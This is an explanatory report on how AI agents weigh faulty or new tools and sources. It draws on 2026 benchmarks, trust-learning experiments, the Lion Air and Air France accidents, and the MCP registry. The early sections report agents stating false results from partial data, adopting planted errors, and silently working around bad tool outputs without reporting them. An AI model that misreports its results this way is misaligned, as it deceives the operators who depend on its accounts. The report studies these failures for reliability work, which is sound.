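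"Fabricate" is a harsh word for some of these results. The agent that reported $32,000 correctly added up the rows it had but failed to count them. The paper's claim that the type of fault matters more than the model is true but modest, since fault type explains 6.1 percent of the variation in false results and the model explains 3.8 percent. The models still differed clearly. Claude Haiku 4.5 finished nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9 against 67.6 percent) but stated false results more than three times as often. DeepSeek-V4, the most careful of the four, had a false-result rate of 5.5 percent overall and 27.2 percent on partial data.

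Missing data was also the hardest case in *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which disturbs different stages of an agent's work. Altering a tool's output hurt every model more than altering the user's request or the tool's interface. When evidence was removed from the output, only 49 of 144 cases were answered correctly by at least one model.

Such faults also occur in real tools. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured three kinds of silent fault in 15 real APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from one another. Without a safeguard, seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0 percent of cases and three frontier models in 70.2 percent. An agent usually has no memory of what such an API should return, so these rates measure how exposed agents are to silent faults more than how unreasonable they are.

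### How sure an agent sounds when it is wrong

An agent that accepts a bad return could limit the damage by sounding unsure. Whether it does seems to depend on the tool. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, state its confidence in each answer. They compared the model without a tool, with a tool it had only a prompt to guide it in using, and with a tool it had trained on. They then averaged its confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three setups:

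| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA, search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 math contest, code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500, code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

All of these answers were wrong, so the model's confidence should ideally have been low throughout, but using search raised it while using code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a faulty program often crashes or prints an error, which alerts the model to a problem, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The model may then treat the search itself as adequate checking, and take passages that share words with the question as support for its answer.

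That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. The model used search for factual questions and code for mathematics, so the difference could come from the subject rather than the tool. Code also improved only on a very poor starting point, and the model was still 87 to 89 percent sure of its wrong answers after training. The model has only 3 billion weights, far fewer than the models most companies would use.

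If the explanation is right, code makes a model more careful only when its errors are obvious. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the fault planted in the Python tool never caused a crash. The tool returned an ordinary-looking number, and the models adopted more than a third of the plausible errors. An operator shouldn't assume that an agent will be cautious with a calculator or a database just because the tool gives exact answers.

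### Tools without a history

In the main comparisons of these experiments, agents could not tell whether a tool was new or old. Yang and colleagues' study described what its search tool did, but not how long it had been in use or how often it had been right. In a separate trial, they labeled search results by source and reliability, but no label gave a tool's age or track record. Models also know tools like web search and Python well from training, so the results may reflect trust in familiar tools more than trust in unfamiliar ones.

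The agents couldn't have learned a tool's reliability either, because they started each question afresh. So the experiments can't show whether an agent would give the invoice company's new exchange-rate service less weight than the old one. To test that, someone would have to show agents the same two conflicting rates and change only what they are told about the second service's history. Half would read that it is a week old and unchecked, and half that a bookkeeper has checked it for a year.

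If agents ignore the history, new tools would do more damage because they are wrong more often. Suppose an agent adopts 68 percent of the wrong rates it receives from either service. It would act on fewer than one wrong rate per hundred lookups from the old service, which is wrong about 1.1 percent of the time, and about seven from the new one, which is expected to be wrong 10 percent of the time.

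## Experiments in which models learn from a track record

Several studies published in 2026 give language models a history of how often a source has been right, which those agents lacked. The source is usually a person or another model rather than a software tool, but the task is still to decide from past results how much to rely on it.

### Picking out the better source

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a log of river forecasts that two people in an invented village had made over twenty weeks. One forecaster was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. The models chose to consult the better one 96 to 100 percent of the time. They also gave a new forecast more credence when it came from the better forecaster. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference ranged from 15.5 points for Llama 3.3 to 41.1 points for Qwen3.5.

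Laplace's rule would put the two forecasters' reliability at 86 and 50 percent, a gap of 36 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close, at 37.8 points, while GPT-5 gave the record about half as much weight, at 19.3.

Guan also tested how much the record affected the models' trust on other subjects. The same two people offered explanations of local events, such as a summer fever blamed on goat pens. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 favored the better river forecaster as strongly on these explanations as on river levels. Llama hardly favored either person, and the other three models were in between. Someone who predicts river levels well doesn't necessarily know what causes fevers, so GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 seem to have relied too much on the record. An agent with this habit might trust a currency service on Argentine pesos because the service has been right about euros.

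Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, studied agents that see other models' answers to a question and those models' answers to earlier questions. They began with two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and trained small models to give correct final answers. Then they swapped the peers' roles on the final question. A model that had learned which peer to trust should have given that peer's answer, which was now wrong. But when the peers showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B's score on math problems fell only from 86.5 to 81.1 percent, so it had mostly been judging the current answers and ignoring the history.

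Their remedy splits the task in two. The model first sees only the history and names the most reliable peer. It then sees the new question, the peers' answers and its own summary, but not the history. During training it receives one reward for naming the right peer and another for the right final answer. This raised Qwen 2.5-3B's score on the math problems from 86.5 to 100 percent, and from 73.0 to 81.1 percent when the peers gave answers without reasoning. Adding the reward for naming the peer without splitting the task lowered the answers-only score to 62.2 percent, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

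The main tests used four peers and five earlier questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, four of the five models tested named the reliable peer in more than 90 percent of cases. On GPQA, a set of harder science questions, the three larger models named it in 85 to 93 percent of cases and two small Qwen models in only 40 to 53 percent. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The sample histories that Zhou and colleagues print don't mark which answers were right, so the models had to work that out themselves. This probably explains why the small models did worse on questions too hard for them.

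Even the high rates come from an easy version of the problem, in which one peer had always been right and the other three had always been wrong. Two exchange-rate services that are right 99 and 90 percent of the time would be harder to tell apart, because both would have perfect records over five questions more than half the time.

Larger models gained from the two-step method without any training. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4 percent when it saw only the peers' current answers and 97.8 percent with the two-step method. GPT-5-mini rose from 84.4 to 87.8 percent, a gain of three questions out of 90. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles, Gemini 3 Flash fell to 66.7 percent and GPT-5-mini to 78.9 percent. Both models were now using the history, which made them vulnerable to errors from a source with a perfect record.

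### Sources with no record

No published experiment appears to vary only whether a source is described as new. The closest is a guessing game by Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. A model must judge whether a colored chip came from an urn of mostly red chips or one of mostly blue chips. It sees one chip, and another participant reports the color of a second. The reports are true 80 percent of the time, but the model isn't given this figure and has to estimate the participant's reliability before using the report.

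A participant's report is worthless if the model estimates the participant's reliability at 0.5. Suppose 70 percent of the chips in one urn are red and 70 percent in the other are blue. If the model sees a red chip directly, the odds are 2.3 to 1 that it came from the mostly red urn. If the participant reports a red chip, the odds are 1.6 to 1 at an estimated reliability of 0.8 and even at 0.5.

The models most often explained their estimates by saying that they had no track record for the participant, but they drew very different conclusions from this. GPT-5.6 Luna ignored the report in 82 to 88 percent of such cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 13 to 35 percent. Across all sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra nearly always chose either 0.5 or 1.0. Claude Opus 5 never ignored a report in 1,320 sessions. In one session, it noted that it had no record for the participant, saw no reason to discount the report,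 and chose 0.9.

Details unrelated to reliability also changed the results. The study is mainly about race. At its high reasoning setting, Luna ignored 46 percent of reports from participants described as Black and 9 percent from those described as white. Calling a participant left-handed or tall also made models ignore more reports. A harmless-looking phrase in a new tool's description might therefore affect how much weight an agent gives the tool.

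Adding a warning that the reports "are not always accurate" made matters worse. At its low reasoning setting, Luna ignored 72 percent of reports for Black-described participants, up from 34 percent, and 37 percent for white-described ones, up from 13 percent. Its average estimate for the participants it did assess fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.77. A developer who warns an agent about an unchecked exchange-rate service, wanting the agent to rely on it slightly less, might similarly find that the agent ignores it entirely.

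The models' estimates improved a great deal with experience. In a longer version of the game, the researchers scored the estimates over twelve rounds and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. Luna's estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76, the value Laplace's rule gives for a source that is right 80 percent of the time. Terra and Sonnet 5 also ignored most first reports and ended near 0.8. Opus 5 trusted the source at first and corrected its estimates as results came in. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), a system that stores reliability estimates outside the model, also updates from verified outcomes, starting every adviser at one half.

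A model that starts with a reliability estimate of 0.5 for a new source makes too little use of a good source's first answers. A dozen checked results largely correct the estimate, but it doesn't improve without them. When Arnold and colleagues told Luna that they would score its estimates but never revealed which reports were true, it stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds.

Models also misuse stated reliability figures. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered four-option questions after reading another predictor's choice and its stated accuracy. Both models shifted toward the predictor's choice even when its accuracy was 25 percent, which is no better than chance, or 0 percent, which is a reason to rule that choice out. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared models' reactions to advice of stated accuracy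 with those of an ideal reasoner. Advice that contradicted a model's first answer changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have, while advice that agreed had about the right effect.

Knowing a source's name also does little to help models weigh its claims by reliability. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) attributed numerical claims to 132 real news sites and measured how far 13 models moved toward each claim. The models moved further for the more reliable sites at a rate close to chance. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Many of these models are now old, but the newer and larger ones did no better.

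### How checking falls and rises with experience

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by how much an agent spends to check its partners. Four agents play a game in which they need a four-part password to escape. Each knows one part and can spend a coin to check another agent's part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if no agent submits a password in a round, the game eliminates one at random. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that controlled when it was wrong. For comparison, Chen also ran agents that remembered nothing from earlier games.

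| Checks per game | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a scripted partner that was always right, the four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 percent. They were learning to trust the whole team, not just that partner. The distribution of Opus's checks suggests that the partner accounted for less than a third of the drop.

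One mistake in the first game led Gemini 3.1 Pro to check the partner as often as it would a stranger, even after many correct answers. GPT-5.1 still checked somewhat less than it would with strangers, but it directed 48 percent of its checks at the partner that had made the mistake, up from 7 percent in the comparison games. Sonnet checked no more often than it did with a faultless partner.

The timing of failures also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its later checks at the partner when it had failed in the first two games, but only 24 percent when it had failed in the first and fifth. The Beta model treats these two records alike, and a rule that discounts old results would rate the second partner lower, since one of its failures is more recent. Extra suspicion after two failures in a row can still be sensible, because a persistent fault like a frozen feed produces that pattern, but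 it is harder to justify after a long run of correct answers. These comparisons are rough, with only five to ten runs per condition.

Constant checking did not keep agents safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most in games where the partner sometimes failed, but its agents survived 44 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for GPT-5.1. In 99 percent of its deaths, the agents died because nobody had submitted a password. The game's penalty for delay is severe, so this result applies best to agents with urgent work.

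### Whether the checking is worth its cost

Chen's game shows that models adjust their checking, but not how much checking would have been best. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the best choice exactly. Each scenario has three successive decisions, with options such as delegating a job to a partner, testing the partner, helping it or doing without it. The prompt states how likely the partner is to succeed, how its reliability may change and what everything costs. Chu and Huang worked backward from the last decision to find the choice with the lowest expected total cost, including its effect on later decisions.

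In one scenario, a partner has a 70 percent chance of being good at a type of job, in which case it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 30 percent of the time. If its first job succeeds, the chance that it is good rises to 87.5 percent. A software update then has a 40 percent chance of resetting its quality, with good and bad equally likely. This lowers the chance that it is good to 0.6 × 87.5 + 0.4 × 50 = 72.5 percent, so the next job of the same type has a 73.5 percent chance of success. Failure on that job would cost 12, so the expected loss is 3.18. A guaranteed backup costs 3.50, so the agent should use the partner again. If the first job had failed, the expected loss would be 5.88 and the agent should pay for the backup. Results on a different type of job should not affect the decision.

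GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9 percent of scenarios, so a strong model can do the task well. The other six models did so in 56.5 to 81.5 percent. Averaged over all of a model's decisions, right and wrong, the excess cost was at most 8 percent of the gap between the best and worst options. The average was much higher for wrong decisions alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose wrongly in 185 of 972 decisions, and the excess cost of those mistakes averaged roughly 40 percent of the gap.

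| Model | All three choices right | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | Best first choice when work itself gives information (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
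| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

The researchers also gave the models 36 pairs of histories that differed in one respect, such as whether a partner had passed or failed a check. This difference changed the best choice in 31 pairs but not in the other five. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed their choice exactly when they should have in all 36 pairs, but they got both choices right in only 35, 31 and 34 pairs, respectively. In one pair, the agent should have kept a partner's ordinary contract after a passed check and moved to a costlier performance contract after a failed one. Gemini and Sonnet responded to the evidence but bought too much protection both times, choosing the performance contract after the pass and an even costlier guaranteed contract after the failure.

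The needless and useful tests in the table come from 74 scenarios that resemble adding a new tool. The agent works with two partners and may test one of them before the work begins. One partner may later be replaced, while the other stays. The test was worth running in 42 scenarios and needless in the other 32. Across the seven models, agents ran 48 percent of the needless tests and skipped 7 percent of the useful ones. Sonnet tested almost every time, whether or not the test was worth running.

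The models ran 107 of the 108 needless tests on the partner that would stay. That partner is the more sensible one to test, because a result for a partner that may soon leave can quickly become useless. But 61 of the 108 tests had no value, because no result could have changed a later decision. The other 47 had some value, but less than their price. In one case, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a source. The result would save an average of 0.046 in later decisions, so testing raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Six of the seven models bought the test, which would have been worth its price only if about six and a half times as much had been at stake.

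In these scenarios, models will spend money to confirm what they have already learned about a partner that isn't changing. The scenarios don't show whether models test newcomers too little, because the agent chooses its test before any replacement arrives.

### Information from ordinary work

In 15 other scenarios, the agent could learn about a partner just by choosing the right way to work with it. In one, two advisers each suggest a shipping route. Reserving both routes has an expected cost of 1.837 for the first job, slightly less than the 1.860 for following one adviser. But the agent then learns only whether at least one route worked. Following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which improves the next two decisions and lowers the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681.

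Sonnet made the better first choice in only one of the 15 scenarios. Seven of the scenarios had a counterpart in which the agent could buy similar information as an explicit audit, and Sonnet bought the audit every time. It evidently gives weight to information labeled as a check but fails to account for the same kind of information when it comes from doing the job. An agent like this could use a new exchange-rate service for months in ways that never reveal which service was right.

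Mistakes like these could come from misjudging the partner or from choosing badly despite a correct judgment. To separate the two, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states in 24 further scenarios. Among 396 directly comparable decisions, this fixed 18 errors and introduced 10 new ones. The probabilities help a model that has misread the evidence, but they don't include the cost of each action or its effect on later decisions, so a model can still choose badly. This explains the remaining errors better than the new ones. Each model made each decision only once per condition, so some of the fixes and new errors may be due to chance.

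### Too many checks and too much belief

The same model can check too much in one setting and still accept errors too readily in another. Claude Sonnet 5 bought 29 of 32 needless tests, and it was also one of the four strong models that adopted 49 to 59 percent of the plausible search errors that Yang and colleagues planted.

The prompts may explain much of the difference. In the benchmark, the prompt says that the partner may fail and lists a test as an available action. In the search experiment, the agent receives a fluent answer with no hint that anything is wrong. Models may be reacting to the mention of unreliability more than estimating how likely an error is. The warning that made Luna ignore reports fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by offering the same faulty tool with and without a stated error rate and a check at a set price.

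The excess checking may also be less of a problem in practice than in the benchmark. A test is worthless only if the stated probabilities are exactly right, and an operator rarely has exact probabilities for a real tool. A result that may not be worth buying for two more jobs could be useful for hundreds of invoices if the company keeps the service for a year.

The models' skill at reading records may help less in practice, because most of these experiments supplied a correct and complete history or reported outcomes truthfully. An agent that keeps its own record would count every error it fails to notice as a success. The histories Zhou and colleagues used come closest to this situation, because the models had to grade the old answers themselves. With those histories, the small models often failed to identify the one reliable peer on the hardest questions.

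## Accidents and field reports involving faulty sources

In the experiments, researchers connected the tools, chose the faults and knew the right answers. In ordinary use, somebody has to install a tool, test it, give the agent permission to call it and report its problems, and any of these steps can go wrong. Aircraft accidents show this well because investigators trace a wrong reading back through the cockpit, the logbook and the repair shop. Like AI agents, an aircraft's flight computers act on data from sources that can be wrong, though they aren't language models.

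### The replacement sensor on Lion Air flight 610

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how a sensor that an engineer had installed the day before fed the aircraft wrong data.

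The sensor measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX has one of these sensors on each side of its nose. Each has a small vane that turns with the airflow and two internal resolvers that measure the vane's position.

The old left sensor had an intermittent wiring fault. On several flights in the preceding days, warning flags had replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's display, which led an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, to replace the sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees higher than the sensor on the right. This error was harder to detect than the old one because the warnings it set off in flight were about other instruments and none identified the sensor. The aircraft's computers kept using its readings.

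The replacement was new to this aircraft but had already been used on another airline's plane, where it caused similar warning flags in 2017. Xtra Aerospace, a company in Florida, then repaired it. KNKT concluded that Xtra had most likely calibrated it wrongly.

To calibrate the sensor, a technician sets each resolver to 45 degrees while the vane is at zero. Xtra's meter had a switch that made it show angles relative to an earlier position. In a demonstration, investigators flipped the switch when a resolver was at 25 degrees, after which the meter read 25 degrees too low. A technician who turned the resolver until the meter showed 45 would have set it to 70. Both resolvers ended up with the same error, so comparing them would not have revealed it. The final test didn't reveal it either, because it used the same meter on the same setting. The investigators found no written instructions for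 using the meter.

The next chance to catch the error was the installation test. The recommended equipment wasn't available in Denpasar, so the engineer used an approved alternative, which was to move the vane to three positions and read the angles on one of the aircraft's computers. Boeing and American investigators later tried this method on a sensor that they had deliberately set about 33 degrees off:

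| Vane position | Correct reading | Reading from the faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 0°, give or take 5° | −31.9° |
| Upper stop | 100°, give or take 5° | 67.6° |
| Lower stop | −100°, give or take 5° | A message that the sensor was invalid |

The method would also have caught a 21-degree error. The engineer in Denpasar said the result had been satisfactory, but hadn't written down the readings, and some of the photographs offered as evidence showed a different aircraft. KNKT could not determine whether the engineer had done the test properly. The engineer also ran a built-in test, which showed no current faults. The aircraft's computers monitor the sensor's circuits, which can work normally even when the sensor is miscalibrated.

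That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta as flight 043. Just after takeoff, the captain's control column began to shake, which is a stall warning, and continued for about 96 minutes. The captain handed control to the first officer, then compared both pilots' displays with the standby instrument and concluded that the left side was wrong. When the aircraft repeatedly pushed its own nose down, the captain switched off the electric motor that adjusts the tail, and the crew flew on to Jakarta. Before departure, the engineer had told the captain about the earlier fault and the new sensor. KNKT found that this helped the captain identify the problem. On flight 610, the cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the aircraft's earlier problems.

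The captain of flight 043 logged a warning light and disagreements in the speed and altitude readings, but not the shaking column or the use of the switches. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to calculate speed and altitude, so the bad sensor had made other instruments look faulty. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the pressure equipment behind those instruments, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft after the tests passed. The troubleshooting procedures for the logged problems didn't include a check of the angle readings.

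Boeing had designed an alert for this situation, which was supposed to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. The matching procedure would have sent the engineer to the angle readings. But because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

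The flight recorder was already storing the 21-degree difference as flight 610 accelerated down the runway. After the crew retracted the flaps, a function called MCAS, which pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is too high, began acting on the left sensor's reading alone. It activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter it enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

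Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly correct an unwanted activation, so it put the failure in a hazard category that allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. Comparing the two sensors couldn't have shown which was wrong, but a disagreement would have been reason enough to turn MCAS off, because the aircraft could fly without it, as flight 043 had done for well over an hour. Similarly, if holding a payment does little harm, the invoice agent can wait when exchange rates disagree, even if it doesn't know which one is wrong.

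Extra checks on new parts would not have been enough to make this design safe. In March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia. According to preliminary findings summarized by KNKT, both of its angle-of-attack sensors read normally during the takeoff roll. Shortly after takeoff, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right read 15.3. Continuously comparing the two readings can catch a fault that develops after installation, which an installation test cannot do.

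### Three probes that iced up together

Comparing sources helps much less when one cause affects them all. On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, traces the accident's start to wrong airspeeds, probably caused by ice crystals in the aircraft's Pitot probes. The probes are forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure, which computers use to calculate speed.

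The A330 has three such probes, each supplying a separate speed calculation. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers discard it and average the others. If those two also disagree too much, the computers reject them as well and switch to a mode that gives the pilots less protection against mistakes.

This works well when one probe fails, but high-altitude ice crystals can block several at once. Suppose the true speed is 270 knots and two blocked probes give 150 and 155. The middle value is 155, so the computers would discard the only correct speed because it differs most from the others. The A330's computers also switch modes if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which could catch this error. That test works even when all three probes give the same wrong speed,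 because it compares the new value with the previous one. An invoice agent could similarly hold a payment if the euro appeared to gain 3 percent in a minute, no matter how many services agreed.

Routine maintenance was unlikely to reveal the icing problem. Mechanics looked at the probes every day, and about every 21 months they cleaned them and tested the heating. BEA explains that ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe and collect inside it when there are too many for the heater to melt. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two, so a mechanic on the ground would find no ice in the probe.

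The aircraft had been in service for four years. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, its probe design had a known problem with icing, and Airbus and Air France had begun making modifications but had not yet reached this aircraft. A good average over thousands of ordinary flights would have been weak evidence of how the probes behaved among ice crystals, just as a currency service's record on euros is weak evidence of its accuracy on pesos.

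The computers detected the problem, and the Flight Safety Foundation describes the flight control system as "reacting as designed" when it rejected the airspeed data. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and at least two of the three speeds were right again by 2:10:46. But by then the pilot at the controls had put the aircraft into a climb. The stall warning sounded at 2:10:51, the crew never recognized the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four minutes later. BEA simulated the first 49 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and found that, without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft's pitch and altitude would have changed only a little.

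The safeguard thus depended on two people taking over suddenly, at night and at high altitude. Air France trained its pilots for unreliable airspeed readings, but the simulator exercise covered only low altitudes, and pilots said it involved little or no surprise. Handing a problem to a person is a common safeguard for AI agents too. If the invoice agent finds that its two exchange rates conflict, it may ask the bookkeeper, but a message that arrives minutes before a deadline and doesn't explain how to find the right rate won't help much.

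Lion Air's engineers had a good sensor on the other side of the aircraft to compare with the new one. On the Air France flight, a fourth probe of the same design might well have frozen with the others. So when a company wants a second opinion, a new tool that works differently may be more informative than another established tool with the same weakness, even if the new tool is somewhat less accurate overall.

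### A new search tool that agents could not call

An operator can also misjudge a new tool because the agent never uses it. In *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing*, Saxton (2026) describes building a search tool for a system of agents at home and planning a two-week trial of it in September 2026. The agents would run a set of searches on the first day and repeat them on the fourteenth, and Saxton would compare the results to decide whether to keep the tool.

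Saxton checked the setup beforehand. Every agent's file listed the new tool, and the agents had instructions to prefer it and to use the old one only if they had to. When Saxton called the new tool directly with a typical question, it returned a correct answer.

On the first day, Saxton also ran one job as a scheduled task, with only the permissions such a task normally has. The system refused the agent's request for the new tool because nobody had added it to the list of permitted tools, which did include the old one. Without that test run, every scheduled agent would have requested the new tool, been refused, and used the old one as instructed. The results would have looked fine, and the only sign of trouble would have been one line in each transcript.

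The trial would then have compared the old tool with itself. Saxton thinks the two sets of results would have matched perfectly, and admits that this would have been pleasing. A perfect match should have been a warning, since two different search tools are unlikely to return exactly the same results. The mistake would be harder to spot with exchange rates, because two good services should nearly always agree.

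A hidden fallback like this also corrupts a tool's track record. Suppose the invoice company made the same mistake, and the old service supplied 30 correct rates that the company credited to the new one. The company's estimate of the new service's reliability would rise from 90 to 97.5 percent, although the new service had not answered any queries. If the company later fixed the permission and relaxed its checks at the same time, it would be relying on an untested service.

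Saxton fixed the permission in about a minute but took longer to work out why the earlier checks had passed. The direct call had bypassed the permission system, and naming a tool in an agent's file doesn't authorize the agent to call it. "I'd only asked the things that couldn't say no," Saxton writes. Xtra's final test of the Lion Air sensor had the same weakness if, as the investigators suspected, the meter was still on the wrong setting.

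Saxton now has the agent itself make the test call, started the usual way with its usual permissions. Scheduled jobs, interactive sessions and sub-agents need separate tests because their permissions can differ. An operator could also record which tool produced each answer and count the new tool's calls before comparing results; here, a count of zero would have revealed the problem immediately.

### Errors that never become reports

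A silent error appears in a public report only if somebody notices it, traces it to the tool and decides to tell others. One test run revealed Saxton's problem. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* found that agents often recover from a bad result without mentioning it. An operator who finds a wrong answer can't easily tell whether the tool returned it or the model made it up, unless the system has kept the tool's output. A company may also prefer not to publish an error that did it little harm, or one that embarrasses a supplier.

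Reports can fail to convey a serious problem even in an industry with strict reporting rules. Flight 043 legally qualified as a serious incident, which required an official investigation. The captain reported the flight to Lion Air that night but didn't mention that the control column had been shaking. The manager on duty thought the report described a routine technical problem, and the safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after flight 610 crashed.

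It is very hard to estimate from case reports how often new tools fail. Most cases that become public either did serious harm or happened to be caught and written about by somebody. Hardly anybody writes up a new sensor or search tool that worked as expected, so the reports don't give the total number of new tools needed to calculate a failure rate.

One accident gives only a very rough failure rate, even when total use is known. KNKT estimated that the 737 MAX fleet had flown 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash. With two angle-of-attack sensors per aircraft, that makes one failure in a million sensor-hours. But with only one failure, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 180,000 sensor-hours to one in 40 million. Over the previous 17 years, Boeing had counted 25 stall warnings on 737s, mostly due to failed angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million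 flight hours. That is about one in 19 million sensor-hours, which is within the interval, so the crash alone can't show that sensors on the MAX failed more often than those on earlier 737s.

Neither figure measures the risk from a newly repaired sensor. To estimate that risk, somebody would have to count the repaired sensors airlines had installed and how many of those gave wrong readings, including the ones that never caused an accident.

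## What a tool's origin and labels reveal before it is used

An operator has no failure counts for a new tool, so it has to start from whatever else it can find out. The invoice company can look up who runs its second exchange-rate service, read the documentation and see how many other businesses use it. These facts are evidence of accuracy only if they are true of accurate tools more often than of inaccurate ones.

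Suppose the company thinks nine services in ten are sound, and that 80 percent of sound services but only 40 percent of faulty ones publish detailed documentation. Finding detailed documentation then doubles the odds that this service is sound, from 9:1 to 18:1. But a language model can now write such documentation in minutes. Once 80 percent of faulty services have it too, finding it leaves the odds at 9:1.

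| What an operator can check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher | Who is responsible for the tool | Whether they are competent |
| Signature | Who signed the content, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the content is right |
| Registry entry | The tool's name, version and location | Whether anybody has tested it |
| Version history | How long the tool has existed and how often it changes | Whether the changes broke anything |
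| Documentation | What the tool is supposed to return | Whether it does |
| Number of users | That the tool probably runs | Silent errors that no user has noticed |
| Independent accuracy test | How often one version was right on the test questions | Later versions and other kinds of request |

Documentation could explain why the two exchange rates differ, without any test. If the new service's documentation describes its rate as the price of euros in cash, then 1.2010 is probably accurate but not what the agent needs. User numbers are better evidence against errors that users would notice than against errors they wouldn't. If a thousand businesses used a service that kept timing out, some of them would have complained. But if none of them compares the rates with anything, their use of the service isn't evidence that the rates are accurate.

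### How a registry verifies a publisher

The Model Context Protocol, the standard many agents use to connect to tools, has an official registry of publicly available servers. According to the protocol's guide *The MCP Registry*, each entry gives a server's name, where to find it and how to run it. The registry doesn't hold the software itself.

Under the Model Context Protocol's instructions for publishers, a provider that wants to publish as `com.example/rates` has to prove that it controls the domain example.com. The provider generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in the domain's DNS records, which normally only the domain's owner can edit. To log in, it signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature with the public key. Instead of using DNS, the provider can put the public key in a file at a fixed address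 on its website. Someone without a domain can log in through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and publish under a name that includes their GitHub username.

Only an organization's owners on GitHub can publish under its name. Previously, any member could, and so could have overwritten the organization's entries. According to Glama (2026), a directory that reproduces the official requirements, publishers must also show that they control the software package an entry points to.

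These checks stop a stranger from publishing under a bank's domain, but not from registering a similar domain and publishing under that. A GitHub account is also free, so a provider with a bad record can come back under a new name, and agents will again have no track record to judge it by.

The registry's maintainers make almost no attempt to judge quality. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work at all, but they leave up servers that are buggy or have security flaws. The Model Context Protocol group responsible for the registry also considers ranking or selecting servers outside its scope. Portel, a software project that uses the registry, notes that the registry has no download counts, user ratings or reputation scores. The maintainers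 expect marketplaces that copy the registry's data to add them.

Two entries can also lead to the same service. The Model Context Protocol documentation warns against inferring ownership or endorsement from a shared web address, because different publishers can list the same one. If the invoice company added two such entries as independent sources of exchange rates, they would always agree, so their agreement would be no evidence that a rate was correct.

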